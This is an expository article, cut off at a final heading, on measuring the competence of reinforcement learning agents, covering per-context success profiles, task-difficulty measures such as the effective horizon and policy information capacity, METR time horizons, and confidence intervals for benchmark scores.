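# Evaluating the competence of reinforcement learning agents in tasks of varying complexity

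## What does it mean to call a reinforcement learning agent competent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Researchers have trained agents to play Atari games and StarCraft II, walk on robot legs, drive, and control the magnetic fields that hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Because an agent learns its behaviour instead of following a written list of rules, people have to run it to find out what it can do, and they usually report its average score over many runs. An agent's competence is how reliably it achieves the goal of its task under each of the conditions it may meet, which is more detailed than an average score.

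### Learning from reward

At every time step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a game screen. It chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where each training example comes with the correct answer. A reinforcement learning agent gets only the reward, sometimes long after the decision that led to it. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as when the game is over, the robot has fallen or the time is up. Its trace is the recorded sequence of observations, actions, rewards and internal signals.

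Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and close to 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Bista's running example is a drone that provides a wireless network to users on the ground. When its battery is low, the drone can still earn immediate reward by hovering above a dense crowd. Flying off to recharge gives up that reward but lets the drone continue its mission, so it can have the higher return.

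An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that the agent's actions bring higher returns. Many algorithms also learn an estimate of the value function, which gives the expected return from a given state onwards if the agent follows its policy. Training has several sources of randomness, including the network's initial parameters, the actions the agent tries and random events in the environment. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two training runs that differ only in their seed produce two different agents.

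An agent can earn a high return without succeeding at its task. Bista distinguishes the reward, which is a training signal, from the metric, which is a claim about how well the system works. A network controller that is rewarded too heavily for throughput may raise its return while the slowest messages take longer and longer to arrive. Even a sensible reward needs interpretation. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a small maze where the only reward is a 1 at the exit, so the discounted return depends only on the number of steps. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the exit in 15 to 17 steps has a return of about 0.85. An agent that takes a thousand steps to find the exit has a return of nearly zero, about the same as one that never finds it, so anyone measuring competence first has to decide whether a slow arrival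 counts as success.

### A family of tasks

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a distribution over starting states. Each Markov decision process describes a single environment, such as a particular robot on a particular floor.

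Real tasks vary in their conditions. For example, the floor may be wet, the load heavy, or the corridor full of people. A contextual Markov decision process models this variation. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes it as a family of related Markov decision processes. They share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states depend on a context c. The context specifies every condition that can vary, such as gravity, payload, sensor noise, map layout and terrain.

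*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which c stays fixed during an episode, changes between episodes, and is hidden from the agent. Its example is a legged robot on tiles, gravel or ice. The robot isn't given a friction coefficient, so it has to infer the ground from the results of its own movements. An evaluator working in a simulator, unlike the agent, can usually set c at will and read its exact value.

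Competence can now take an exact form. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines the expected discounted return of a policy separately for each context:

J(π, c) = E[ G | policy π, context c ]

Here E is the average over everything that chance still decides once π and c are fixed. Where an episode simply succeeds or fails, the corresponding quantity is a probability:

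C(π, c) = P( success | policy π, context c )

Competence is this whole function, a profile with one value for every setting of the conditions. The usual training objective collapses it into a single number. *NASimJax* (2026), on a simulator for training agents in penetration testing (authorised attacks on computer networks), gives the objective in its standard form, as the expected return averaged over a distribution p(c) of contexts:

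average = Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

A gain under common conditions can make up for a loss under rare ones in that sum, and the total will not show it.

A toy problem from Biedenkapp illustrates this. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ. Biedenkapp uses it to show that an agent that cannot observe the context has no way to find the right action. The problem also shows that an average can hide differences between agents. An agent that always plays 1 succeeds every time in context 0 and never in context 1, while an agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in both. If the contexts are equally common, both agents average 50%, as does every other agent that cannot observe the context.

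An agent partly causes some of the conditions it operates under. Biedenkapp separates what the environment imposes, such as gravity, from what the agent's behaviour brings about, such as battery charge or wear in the joints. Battery charge at the start of an episode is an ordinary condition, but by halfway through it depends on how efficiently the agent has been flying. A table of success rates by mid-flight charge would therefore partly measure the skill it was meant to explain.

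### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two robots do the same delivery job, and an evaluator sorts the scenarios (a scenario is one concrete setting of all the conditions) into easy ones in quiet buildings and hard ones in crowded buildings. Agent A succeeds in 95% of the easy scenarios and 25% of the hard ones. Agent B succeeds in 60% of both. Their averages depend on what the evaluator puts into the test:

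| Share of easy scenarios | Average of agent A | Average of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 32% | 60% |

If q is the share of easy scenarios, A's average in per cent is 95q + 25(1 − q), or 25 + 70q. It can be anywhere from 25% to 95% without any change in the agent. On an even mix, A and B have the same average, but no user who knew their profiles would treat them as interchangeable.

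The profile is meant for that user. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) considers a person deciding whether to delegate a task to an autonomous agent, who needs to know that it will make the right decisions under the task's various conditions. The paper adds that a deployed agent selects some action at every step. An ordinary policy has no built-in way to decline a task, so the person must decide when not to use it. With the profiles, that person can send A into quiet buildings and B into crowded ones. On an even mix of the two, this succeeds in 77.5% of scenarios, compared with 60% for either robot alone.

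The arrangement works only if the person can tell the two kinds of building apart beforehand and if crowding is a competency-controlling condition, meaning that changing it changes how well the agent performs or what strategy it uses. To forecast the overall success rate, the person also needs the operational profile, which is how often each kind of scenario occurs in actual use.

B's flat 60% could also be misleading. B might succeed six times in ten in every building, or it might always succeed in six buildings out of ten and never in the other four. The difference could be due to something the evaluator did not record, such as glass doors, which the profile therefore cannot show.

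Agents built on language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, provide a case similar to that of the two robots. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven of them on software engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases and found the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, "complementary rather than ordered". Their task scores correlated only moderately (0.42). They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. With five runs per task, chance probably explains part of some of those gaps, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking.

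In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe an agent's average success rate as the mean of its success probabilities on different tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 0.8 on the remaining quarter, for an average of 0.35. If the shares were swapped, the same agent would average 0.65.

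They also compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The average gain was 14.5 points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail. In banking support, the observed success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28. Many of these changes were within the noise, so the 28 declines may not all be real. Still, an average gain does not guarantee improvement on any particular task.

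### The algorithm, the agent and the conditions

A claim of competence in reinforcement learning can be about a learning algorithm, one trained agent, or that agent under particular conditions. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

To distinguish an agent from an algorithm, Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies. The agents an algorithm produces share tendencies but still differ, partly because their networks start with different random parameters and partly because of what each agent happens to experience. When they trained 30 agents with one algorithm in their simple maze, the best agent did much better than the worst.

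A formula in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) shows what this means for the design of a test. If a researcher trains R agents with different seeds and runs each for S episodes, the variance of the overall average is

variance = V(agents) / R + V(episodes) / (R · S)

where V(agents) measures how much agents from the same algorithm differ from one another, and V(episodes) how much one agent's results vary from episode to episode. Running more episodes per agent shrinks only the part with S in it. For the simulated control tasks in that work, going beyond ten episodes per agent brought only minor gains in precision. Somebody who wants to judge the algorithm should therefore train more agents.

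The advice is different for the owner of a single robot, who needs to know how its one trained policy will perform. The results of networks trained from other seeds are irrelevant to that, and an average over seeds may not describe any real agent. If half the seeds produce agents that always succeed and the other half produce agents that always fail, the average success rate is 50%, although no agent has that rate. The owner needs to run this one policy for many episodes, and for many under each set of conditions to learn how its performance varies. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers list their training and evaluation tasks separately, ideally with no overlap, and avoid aggregate results, since even the ranking of algorithms can change from one environment to the next.

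In *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025), an underwater robot's success rate averaged about 74% over more than 7,000 training iterations and 55% in a final test of 100 episodes. Only the 55% describes the finished agent, because the policy was still changing during training. The paper attributes the drop to harder obstacle layouts in the test, the exploratory early phase of training, and the small number of test episodes.

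Early exploration should have lowered the training success rate, which makes the gap more puzzling. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap either. If the agent's true success rate were 70%, the standard error over 100 episodes would be about 4.6 points, so 55% is more than three standard errors too low. The remaining explanations are that the test layouts were harder or that the agent had adapted too closely to its training layouts. Success rates for each type of layout would help to decide between them. The comparison with a conventional path planner, which succeeded 8% of the time, is more reliable because both systems faced the same test.

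### Performance, capability and difficulty

An evaluator cannot observe a success probability directly. As *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, an agent's true average is a statistic over an infinite number of evaluation runs. The evaluator has only performance in the everyday sense, a finite list of episodes and their outcomes. The evaluator can estimate C(π, c) by counting successes in that list, at least for conditions already tried.

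A claim about capability goes further. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, separate from the demands that each task makes. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. Failure is then ambiguous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a failed performance does not necessarily mean that the underlying competence is missing. (That work uses "competence" for possession of the capability, which is a narrower idea than the profile C.)

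Agent A's 25% in crowded buildings is consistent with an agent that never learned to avoid moving people. It is equally consistent with an agent that avoids people well but has a badly placed sensor that fails whenever somebody stands close. The first fault requires more training, while the second requires repositioning the sensor. The two faults also lead to different predictions for a building where people keep their distance.

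Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators make such inferences all the time without admitting it, because treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what capability is. Plain averaging, for example, assumes that each result is a true score plus random error unrelated to ability. They find that the errors of generative models are instead systematic, with a change of wording or settings shifting the results in a particular direction. Wet floors may do the same to a robot's results. A competence profile partly answers this objection, because the evaluator can include in c any influence they can identify and vary, instead of leaving it in the error. The profile alone does not show why the success rate changes.

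The words "easy" and "hard" need the same care. In *Beyond psychometrics*, Beckmann, Birney and Goode use "complexity" for the demands of the task and the situation, and "difficulty" for how well a person copes with them. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes a similar distinction for artificial agents, treating complexity as a property of the problem and difficulty as relative to the agent solving it. In the delivery example, the number of people in the building is part of the task's complexity. Crowding makes the task far more difficult for agent A but no more difficult for agent B.

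## How can one tell that one task is harder than another?

Researchers often want to rank tasks by difficulty before running any agent, to check that a benchmark covers a range of difficulty or to plan a curriculum, in which an agent trains on easier tasks before harder ones. They have based these rankings on the settings and structure of the tasks, theory, the results of other learners, the time people need, and policies with random parameters. Most of these scales estimate how much training a task requires rather than how often a trained agent will fail at it.

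### Settings and structural counts

The easiest measure of difficulty to obtain is a parameter that the task's designer controls, such as the size of a maze, but difficulty does not always follow the parameter. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, built a software package called Colosseum with eight families of small adjustable tasks. In one family, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward in a few of the cells, and one parameter sets the probability that the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. Raising this probability makes any particular cell harder to reach on purpose, but it also makes the agent's choices matter less, so the agent can estimate their value more easily.

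Another approach is to count parts. For robot arms, the natural count is the number of joints, and Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, set out why more joints should mean a harder task. Each extra joint adds coupled terms to the equations of motion, needs coordination with the others, and enlarges the set of positions the arm may have to reach. Errors also build up along the arm. If every joint angle may be off by ε, the tip of an arm with links of length l₁, l₂, …, lₙ may be off by as much as

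ε · (l₁ + 2l₂ + … + n·lₙ)

because every joint before a link moves that link.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure the complexity of computer tasks by counting steps. They group an agent's recorded clicks and other actions into a hierarchy of steps, each with its own goal, and count the steps at the finest level. They prefer this to counting raw actions, which depend on the agent's interface and habits. To check the count, they asked a language model to compare tasks from adjacent levels of complexity, and it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Because they define complexity as the number of steps a person would expect when planning the task, this check supports the count as a measure of complexity but doesn't show whether tasks with more steps are harder.

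The number of steps did track difficulty in software engineering, where success rates dropped sharply as it rose. But when finding information or coordinating with other people, the agents struggled particularly with the simpler tasks. This is a problem for the summary figure that Wang and colleagues propose, the autonomy level, which is the highest number of steps at which an agent's success rate still reaches a chosen threshold. An agent could miss the threshold on two-step tasks and still have an autonomy level of five.

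### Exact measures for small tasks

When a task has few enough states and actions, a computer can list them all and calculate a precisely defined measure of the task's hardness. Conserva and Rauber divide this hardness into visitation complexity, the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity, the difficulty of working out a good policy from the experience collected.

The standard measure of visitation complexity is the diameter. For each pair of states, there is a minimum expected number of steps to get from one to the other, achieved by the fastest policy. The diameter is the largest of these minimums. A corridor of 11 cells has a diameter of 10, which rises to 20 if half of the agent's moves fail at random. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so moving the goal from the cell next to the agent to the far end leaves it unchanged.

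For estimation complexity, theorists use the sub-optimality gap of an action a in a state s:

Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return from s after taking action a first. The gap between them, Δ, is the expected return lost by choosing a wrong action. Small gaps take a lot of data to detect, so one measure of hardness adds up 1/Δ over all the wrong actions. A gap of 0.1 contributes 10 to the sum, and a gap of 0.001 contributes 1,000. But losing 0.001 hardly matters, and Conserva and Rauber point out that tasks with many tiny gaps are especially easy for an agent that only has to be nearly optimal.

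Conserva and Rauber also calculate the environmental value norm, which is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, in the value of the next state. It is zero for any task without chance events, however large the task is. None of these measures covers both kinds of complexity. Of the four deep reinforcement learning agents that Conserva and Rauber trained, the best was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return of each action. Its results depended mainly on the diameter, while those of the other three depended mainly on the value norm. A task with a larger diameter but a smaller value norm than another could therefore be harder for a DQN and easier for the other agents.

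Those agents received a list of numbers that identified each state, whereas robots and game-playing agents often receive camera images or screen pixels. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, kept the underlying task the same and changed only what the agent observed. Performance often depended more on the form of the observations than on the calculated hardness of the task, which was a poor predictor on its own. More general measures exist but are of little practical use so far. One, the eluder dimension, can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so by this measure all the common benchmark tasks would be infinitely hard.

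### The effective horizon

Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after the right sequence of ten presses. It has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If the lock gives no hint before it opens, a learner has to try about half of them for an even chance of success. In general, a task without chance events that has T steps and A possible actions at each step has Aᵀ sequences. In the worst case, a long task has too many sequences for an agent to search, yet agents learn many long tasks quickly.

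Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain this with a deliberately simple learner:

1. From the current state, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Carry out each sequence, then act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on one step and start again.

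For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of random runs that gives this learner an even chance of finding the best policy. The effective horizon is

H = the minimum over k of ( k + log_A mₖ )

and the learner needs T²·Aᴴ steps of experience in total. H replaces the full length T in the exponent. For the lock, H is about as large as T. If every correct press earned a reward, H would be small and would barely grow with the length of the sequence. It would stay just as small if the lock paid out all those rewards at the end, because random runs that begin with a correct press still earn more on average.

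In the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a road, choosing among three actions at each step. The first 50 steps have an effective horizon (H) of at most 10.2, for which the formula gives about 180 million training steps, compared with roughly 10²⁵ in the worst case. DQN and another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both needed fewer than 1.5 million. The estimate was more than a hundred times too high, so H is better for ranking tasks than for predicting training times.

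Laidlaw and colleagues tested the ranking on 155 tasks without chance events, taken from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid grid worlds. Among the tasks that an algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the H-based estimate and training time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For the worst-case formula, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. The training times of the two algorithms correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted one algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time did.

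In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the highest return if it acted at random from then on. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks (77%) within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). Many popular benchmark tasks appear to be easy in this way.

Calculating H requires a complete table of the task, which nobody has for a walking robot or a city street. H also leaves out generalisation, which is when an agent applies what it learned in one state to a similar one. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to tasks with chance events. In its experiments, difficulty varied widely even within one game. On one level of CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, the slowest algorithm needed 280,000 steps and the fastest 10,000. On two other levels, no algorithm succeeded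 within five million steps.

### Other learners and people as yardsticks

Researchers who have no table of a task can run many learning algorithms on it and average their results. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) did this with up to 23 combinations of algorithm and settings per task. They rescaled the average return so that 0 is the worst return of a random policy and 1 is the best return anybody obtained. The method takes a lot of computation, and its result depends on which algorithms are included. It also can't distinguish between tasks that every algorithm fails, because they get the same score.

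For agents built on language models, the most prominent scale is the time that people need. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has people and AI agents do the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. It can be written as

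P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets the steepness, and h is the agent's time horizon, the human time at which the curve passes 50%. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The tasks come from three sets, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists as machine learning research problems, a broader range of software engineering tasks, and short computer tasks. An agent fails at some tasks shorter than its time horizon and completes some longer ones, so Epoch AI's description of the horizon as the longest task a model can complete is too simple.

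Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives time horizons of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. All these models are older than those in the software engineering comparison above. The newest point on the chart of METR's estimates in Poleg's *The Task Horizon* is from April 2026. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity delays some measurements and that it skips some models entirely.

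The scale is running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 added longer ones, but METR (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of that version that relatively few of the tasks are still too hard for the latest models. A horizon of 12 or 16 hours is therefore estimated from a handful of long tasks and an assumed curve shape. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the estimated hours.

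Wang and colleagues object in principle to measuring difficulty by human time, because it mixes the demands of the task with the abilities of the people who do it. A programmer who knows a codebase may fix a problem in ten minutes that would take a newcomer a day. A task can also take people a long time for reasons that hardly affect a machine, such as having to copy a thousand records by hand. The problem is worse in robotics. People cross a cluttered room in seconds without thinking, while engineers have worked for decades to make robots do the same.

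### Random weight guessing

It is possible to probe a task without any training at all. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose a small neural network that turns the task's observations into actions.
2. Draw all its parameters at random from a normal distribution, and leave them as they are.
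3. Run this untrained policy for 20 episodes and record the returns.
4. Repeat with 10,000 random networks.
5. Sort the networks by their average return, and study how the averages are distributed and how much each network's returns vary.

If many random networks do well, the task is easy in the sense that good policies are common. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, more than 3% of the random networks reached the score that counts as solving the task. At that rate, trying networks at random should take about 33 attempts on average to find a solution, with a 95% chance of finding one within 100. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms.

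The shape of the distribution also helps show how hard a task is. In most of the five tasks, the average scores rise smoothly from the worst network to the best, which suggests that an algorithm can improve a policy in small steps. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a large share of the networks are stuck at the lowest possible score. Small changes to these networks don't improve the score, so a learner has to explore widely.

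Random weight guessing avoids the choice of a learning algorithm but still requires a choice of network, and the same task can look impossible or solvable depending on that choice. In a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, a score of 90 counts as a solution. The best network with no hidden layer scored 0, the best with one small hidden layer scored 44, and the best with two scored 96.

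### Policy information capacity

Furuta and colleagues turned these random samples into a single number. Their policy information capacity (PIC) measures how much a policy's parameters reveal about its return:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[ H(R | Θ) ]

R is the return and Θ the randomly drawn policy parameters. H here is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, not the effective horizon. H(R) is the entropy of returns across all policies, and E[H(R | Θ)] is the average entropy of a single policy's returns. PIC is high when returns differ a lot between policies but each policy performs consistently, which should make it easy for a learner to tell good policies from bad ones.

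Four invented tasks show how the formula behaves. In the first three, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the fourth, a perfect episode would have a return of 0. Entropy is in bits.

| Task | H(R) | E[H(R given Θ)] | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the policies always succeed, the rest always fail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every policy succeeds half the time, by luck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One policy in 1,024 always succeeds, the rest always fail | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
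| Each policy always gets −100, −90, −80 or −70, all equally common | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows make sense, because luck makes a task uncontrollable and rare solutions make a task hard to learn. The last row has the highest PIC even though no policy comes close to success, because the formula counts differences between bad policies as much as differences between good and bad ones.

A variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) is meant to focus on good behaviour. It replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O, which is "yes" with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r is the episode's return, r_max is the highest possible return, and η controls how fast the probability falls as the return decreases. Furuta and colleagues choose the η that maximises POIC. Even so, POIC is only about 0.008 bits for the task in the last row, compared with 1 bit for the task in the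 first row.

The first test of both measures was a toy problem in which the agent has to make one, two or three correct choices in a row. As the number of choices rose, PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 and then to 0.050, and POIC fell almost identically. On 12 standard control tasks, the correlation with the average score of trained algorithms was 0.81 for POIC but only 0.37 for the variance of the returns. Because there were only 12 tasks, the approximate 95% interval for the 0.81 is wide, from 0.43 to 0.94.

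PIC did worse against a score based on trained algorithms than against one based on how well random policies do on the task. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.14, so trained algorithms do not reliably do well on tasks where random search does well. Any measure that relies on random policies may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a task is for trained algorithms.

### A test on robot arms

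Standard benchmark tasks differ in so many ways that nobody knows their true order of difficulty. Nkhumise and colleagues therefore built six tasks whose order they could argue for in advance. A robot arm on a horizontal plane has to move its tip to a target, and both the starting position and the target are random. One arm has a single 1-metre link, another has a single 1.65-metre link, and the third has two links of 0.95 and 0.70 metres, which also add up to 1.65 metres.

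Each arm comes with dense rewards, which rise steadily as the tip nears the target, and sparse rewards, which are 0 when the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. Nkhumise and colleagues expected the short single-link arm to be the easiest and the two-link arm the hardest, and they expected dense rewards to be easier than sparse ones.

They confirmed this order by training agents with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, five times per task. With sparse rewards, the plain algorithm never solved the two-link task. It succeeded only with an addition called hindsight experience replay, and even then took much longer than on the single-link arms. They then ran 10,000 random policies for 500 episodes each on every task and calculated both measures. Higher values should mean easier tasks:

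| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links, 1.65 m | 0.046 | 0.946 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranks the three arms in exactly the wrong order, with the two-link arm as the easiest. POIC swaps the two single-link arms. For the two-link arm, it also rates sparse rewards as easier than dense ones, although the sparse version was far harder for trained agents. With sparse rewards, both measures rank the arms correctly. The expected order implies nine comparisons in which only the arm or only the reward changes. PIC gets six of them right and POIC seven.

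In another task, an obstacle stood in the way of the two-link arm. Training took longer, as expected, and PIC fell, but POIC rose to 21.3 thousandths, by far the highest value. The returns formed two bands, depending on whether the arm hit the obstacle. POIC may have been high only because some random policies avoid collisions more consistently than others, and a policy can avoid collisions without reaching the target.

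Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that good policies for these tasks are rare, so random sampling explores mostly bad ones. The second is that a real learner has to explore its environment and moves through the space of policies as it improves, whereas the random sample does not change. Their breakdown of the measures into separate entropy terms did not settle whether this explanation is correct.

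The way they estimated PIC may also have contributed. They sorted the returns into 100,000 narrow bins, but each policy had only 500 episodes. The estimated entropy for each policy therefore cannot exceed ln 500, or about 6.2, while the entropy of all the returns together can approach ln 100,000, or about 11.5. As a result, the estimated PIC could exceed 5 even if the choice of policy made no difference. This hardly affects sparse returns, which are whole numbers from −50 to 0. The dense values of around 4 could be largely an artefact, and the significance tests would not reveal it because they resample the same data. Binning does not explain the errors in POIC, which uses no bins.

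Six tasks are enough to show that neither measure always orders tasks correctly, since one clear counterexample would do, but too few to show how often the measures fail. All six involve the same kind of frictionless arm, and only one family of learning algorithms was used to confirm the order. The arms are also imperfectly matched. They have the same reach, but by the error formula above, the tip of the two-link arm can be off by 2.35ε and that of the long single link by only 1.65ε. This difference makes the two-link arm even harder, so it does not explain the measures' failure, but it means that the arms differ in more than the number of joints.

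The results are compatible with the high correlation that Furuta and colleagues found, because a measure can distinguish balancing a pole from running on two legs and still fail to distinguish two similar arms. Planning a curriculum requires these finer distinctions, so neither measure is safe to use for that purpose without checking it against trained agents.

### Hard to learn and hard to perform

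The ten-press lock is extremely hard to learn but trivial to perform, since an agent that has found the sequence succeeds every time. Conversely, in a game where the environment replaces nine out of ten moves with random ones, an agent may soon find the best policy and still lose most of the time.

Reward shaping separates the two kinds of difficulty because it adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of their 33 MiniGrid tasks. Training times changed, and the effective horizon predicted the changes moderately well. An evaluator cannot rely on training time to predict where a finished agent will fail. For that agent, difficulty under conditions c is its failure probability, 1 − C(π, c).

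Even among learners, the order of tasks by difficulty can depend on the algorithm. In the test on 155 tasks, DQN solved 24 that PPO did not, and PPO solved two that DQN did not. For finished policies, no general ranking can exist because two tasks can call for different actions, so that a policy that succeeds in one fails in the other, as in Biedenkapp's toy problem. A ranking of such tasks has to refer to some population of agents. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this explicit by estimating the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together.

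Some pairs of tasks have an order of difficulty that holds for every policy. For example, any episode in which a robot arm stops within 2 centimetres of its target would also count as a success with a tolerance of 5 centimetres, so no policy can do worse under the looser rule. Removing an obstacle that ends the episode on contact also cannot make any policy do worse, as long as the removal does not change what the agent observes. If the observations change, this guarantee no longer holds, and an agent can fail on a simplified version of the game it was trained on.

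## How far can an average benchmark score be trusted?

Most published estimates of how well agents perform come from benchmarks. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) defines a benchmark as a software library or dataset with guidelines for its standard use and a metric that ranks algorithms. The metric is usually an average over episodes, tasks and training runs. Repeating the test with different seeds, scenarios or software around the agent would change that average.

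### What can change a score

Which of these changes matter depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge one trained agent or the algorithm that produced it.

| Source of variation | Judging one trained agent | Judging an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Irrelevant, because the agent already exists | Matters, because each seed gives a different agent |
| Chance within episodes | Matters | Matters little once each agent has run for enough episodes |
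| Choice of scenarios | Matters, and should match the agent's actual use | Matters |
| Choice of benchmark | Matters if the benchmark stands in for the agent's real job | Matters, because claims about algorithms usually reach beyond one benchmark |
| Test setup | Matters, and should match the setup in actual use | Matters, and includes the algorithm's own settings |

Averaging over more seeds, episodes and scenarios makes a benchmark score more precise, but it does not correct for an unsuitable benchmark or setup, because every run has the same flaw.

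### One agent in one scenario

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 8 of 10 episodes in one scenario, where only chance within the episode varies. Its observed success rate is 80%, but its true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For success rates, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

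( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 8 successes in 10 episodes, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80 in 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 55% to 105% for 8 successes in 10. For 10 successes in 10, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's interval has a lower limit of about 72%.

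The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the evaluator wants the robot's success rate across all buildings, and runs ten episodes in each of ten buildings. If the robot always succeeds in six buildings and never in the other four, it has 60 successes in 100 episodes, and the Wilson interval is about 50% to 69%. But the repeat episodes add almost no information here, so the interval should be based on six successes in ten buildings, which gives 31% to 83%. Visiting 100 buildings once each would have taken the same number of episodes and justified the narrower interval.

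Testing many conditions creates another problem, which statisticians call multiple comparisons. Suppose a robot has a true success rate of 80% under each of 20 conditions, and the evaluator runs ten episodes under each. The chance of five or fewer successes under any particular condition is only 3.3%, but the chance of this happening under at least one of the 20 is 49%. An evaluator who then looks for the worst condition has about even odds of seeing a serious weakness that does not exist. The evaluator can check by running new episodes under that condition, because a result caused by bad luck is unlikely to recur.

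### How many seeds?

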